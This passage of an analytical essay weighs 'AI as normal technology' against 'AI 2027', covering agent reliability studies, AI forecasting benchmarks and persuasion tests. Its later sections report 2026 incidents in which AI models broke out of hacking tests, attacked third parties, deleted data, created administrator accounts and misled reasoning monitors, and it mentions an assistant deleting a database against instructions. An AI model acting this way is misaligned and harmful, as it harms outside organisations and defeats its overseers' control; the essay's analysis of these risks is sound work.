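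Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The headline figure probably understates the progress that matters for delegation. The overall score leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately so that an average can't hide rare disasters. Two measures that make up two ninths of the score, resistance to tool failures and to changes in data formats, had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so it is better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy than of how fast reliability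 is improving.

The researchers recommend that organisations set minimum reliability scores before they move an agent from a trial to real work, which would apply the filter the essay describes. Some companies have gone ahead without such a check. The study cites a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and Narayanan said in the keynote that many companies that rushed to automate were now discovering the downsides. This is market discipline, but it came after the companies had handed over the work.

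Alexander expects delegation to go furthest at AI companies. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That review could mean working through a change line by line or glancing at it and accepting it, and the second would leave the engineer with much less control. Google says it is now moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems work with more autonomy.

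### Agreeing about today's systems

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and three "AI 2027" co-authors published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. At least on this point, the three "AI 2027" co-authors support keeping capable AI from gaining dangerous power (the first arrow) as well as keeping powerful AI from causing harm (the second).

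The agreement covers current systems. In a footnote, the "AI 2027" team adds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once the systems have been rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled. The two sides also disagree about how long AI will remain unreliable. Neither would be very surprised if AI agents still couldn't dependably book a flight at the end of 2029. The "AI 2027" team thinks such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. But both sides accept that if AI matching the best people at everything, including reliability, is built and deployed within the next decade, it won't be a normal technology.

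The joint statement opposes AI control of government decision-making, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society could hand over that control one task at a time. A tax office might let AI check returns, then choose whom to audit, then decide appeals, and no single step would look like handing over control.

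## What have tests and incidents shown since 2025?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that experiments can check. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills could help turn capability into power. A model that could persuade the bookkeeping firm's finance director to do anything could get payments made without having permission to make them itself, and one that could foresee how people would respond to its actions could plan around those responses.

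### The limit on forecasting

The predictions rest on irreducible error, which even the most skilled forecaster can't eliminate because the outcome depends partly on chance. Researchers often measure forecasting error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose that, on everything anyone could know today, a government has a 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A weaker forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22. No forecaster can average below 0.21, however intelligent, so the perfect one does better by only 0.01. In chess, which involves no chance, extra computation keeps improving play. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting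 and persuasion.

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander says he sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, and he uses the history of forecasting to argue the point. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who did better than the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found ways of weighting a crowd's forecasts that could beat any individual. Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, since forecasting is probably closer to its theoretical limit than, say, energy generation.

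Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant the irreducible error to be a fixed number. Better polling lowers it. In the example, a good late poll might move the government's chance to 95%, which would lower the best possible average score from 0.21 to about 0.05. Both people and machines would forecast better with the poll. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that forecasting benefits much from huge amounts of computation, so they expect expert teams with fairly simple tools to extract almost all the useful information from the data.

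The word "simple" keeps the prediction testable, since a team that could consult its AI rival could always match it by deferring.

### AI against the superforecasters

The main test is ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. A program generates the rest from databases, including records of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices.

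In an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. A forecaster who always gave 68% to whatever turned out to happen would score about 0.10, and one who always gave 72% would score about 0.08. The models were improving by 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in 15 months. The institute projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Superforecasters were a little more cautious about AI beating the benchmark outright. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast for that was 2028, in a survey published in February 2026.

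AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, and another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. Alexander regards the broader question as settled in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

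Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute accounts for the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable every month. The objection matters especially for a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they expect people to improve as their tools do, and the comparison has no human scores after 2024.

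On market questions, ForecastBench also gives each forecaster the current market price, so one that simply repeats the price gets the market's score without any skill of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Cassi's system may therefore have passed the median without using any information that the market price didn't already reflect.

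The prediction still holds as worded, because matching the superforecasters isn't outperforming them, many of the questions have little to do with geopolitics, and nobody has yet compared these systems on ForecastBench with a current human team using current tools. But the result also fits Alexander's view that AI will pass the human level and keep improving. If people were already near the limit, AI scores should now level off. If the scores keep falling at the earlier rate, the best systems will reach about 0.065 a year after parity, and it will be hard to maintain that the superforecasters had almost no room to improve.

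### Persuading people to harm themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Their example is "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", a study that measured how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, people talked to a model and then said whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others, the model tried to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity of their own accord, so these tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The researchers had acknowledged this limitation.

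The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring results. A model that failed to win a £20 donation might still be good at fraud. Testing the prediction as worded would require an experiment in which persuaded people lose something they wanted to keep, and trained human persuaders attempt the same task for comparison. A survey of changed opinions doesn't meet the first condition, however large its sample. Researchers can't ethically arrange serious losses, so evidence from real frauds may be more useful than experiments.

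Narayanan and Kapoor also aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. If a model succeeds only because it can keep arguing for six hours, they might not want to count that as better persuasion, though the victim would still lose the money.

Even if the prediction is right, running many copies of a model could make up for its ordinary skill, as in Karnofsky's argument. A model no more persuasive than a good con artist could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

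### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). They occurred during exercises that asked a Claude model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. However, a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet.

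Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. An unreleased research model got into third-party accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

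Nobody at Anthropic caught these attacks in progress. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the fourth, from January, was discovered only in August. The company found no sign that the models had pursued anything beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to evade oversight. It also doesn't report that any of them kept access to the systems they attacked.

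Mythos 5's failure to get money bears directly on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence with an internet connection could acquire it. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency, but it couldn't raise even the price of a phone number. It then found a free email service that the software repository hadn't blocked, and went ahead with that.

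OpenAI's models started with less access. They had no direct connection to the internet and could install software only through an internal server (OpenAI 2026). They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet and looked for the answers to their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research prototype did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the models compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

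Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. It halted the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the prototype. The models kept no known access after the clean-up, but until then their power had outlasted individual test runs. On 19 July, agents using a different model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A list of each model's permissions would not have shown this power, because it came from the leftover material.

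### Bad security or bad behaviour?

One reading is that the companies were careless. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) rejects "AI went rogue" as the lesson of the Hugging Face breach and blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions its models have in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

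Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in September 2026 and largely share this reading. They describe the incidents as primarily a security problem and argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. At Anthropic, people had connected the models to the internet by mistake, as if the finance director had left the bookkeeping model logged in to the bank. At OpenAI, there was a barrier that would probably have contained a less capable model. The models got past it, as if the bookkeeping model had exploited a flaw in the bank's payment software. Their capability gave them power that nobody had granted, by enabling them to defeat an external limit.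 Other external limits then cut that power short, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect layers of defence to work. But limits have to improve as models get better at breaking them.

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. In 2026, they write that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem" and that people will manage it only if they invest enough. They remain cautiously optimistic, but admit that they underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and therefore how quickly models could become good at hacking.

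The other reading, common among people who work on AI safety, is that the models behaved badly and that better outer defences would only hide this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that misconfiguration can't explain. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This large reduction would make the outer defences necessary much less often, but a company running thousands of tests would still depend on them.

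A model's written reasoning can also mislead the AI that monitors it. Anthropic tested AI monitors that read this reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which persuaded the monitor too. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed that simpler AI systems could oversee more capable ones, so it matters whether AI can persuade other AI as well as people.

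### Risk before release

The Hugging Face breach is hardest to reconcile with the guide's statement that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, yet it harmed another company. The statement could still hold if any test with tools and a network counted as deployment, but it would then be nearly true by definition and would no longer support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about development and concentrate on what happens afterwards. Rules that apply when a company releases a model would have come too late for Hugging Face. Linch's *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* proposes rules that would start earlier, including outside auditors for models in internal use, compulsory logs and compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

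Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they neglected this stage, but they say the incidents partly support their view. They had expected dangerous behaviour to become visible while AI was still far from able to do serious harm, and they note that these agents were bad at hiding their traces. Hugging Face noticed within days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, even though the model had not tried to hide it.

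Detecting misuse wasn't always enough to stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misusing the internal server, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the server failed a week later, the company took it offline and tightened access. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.
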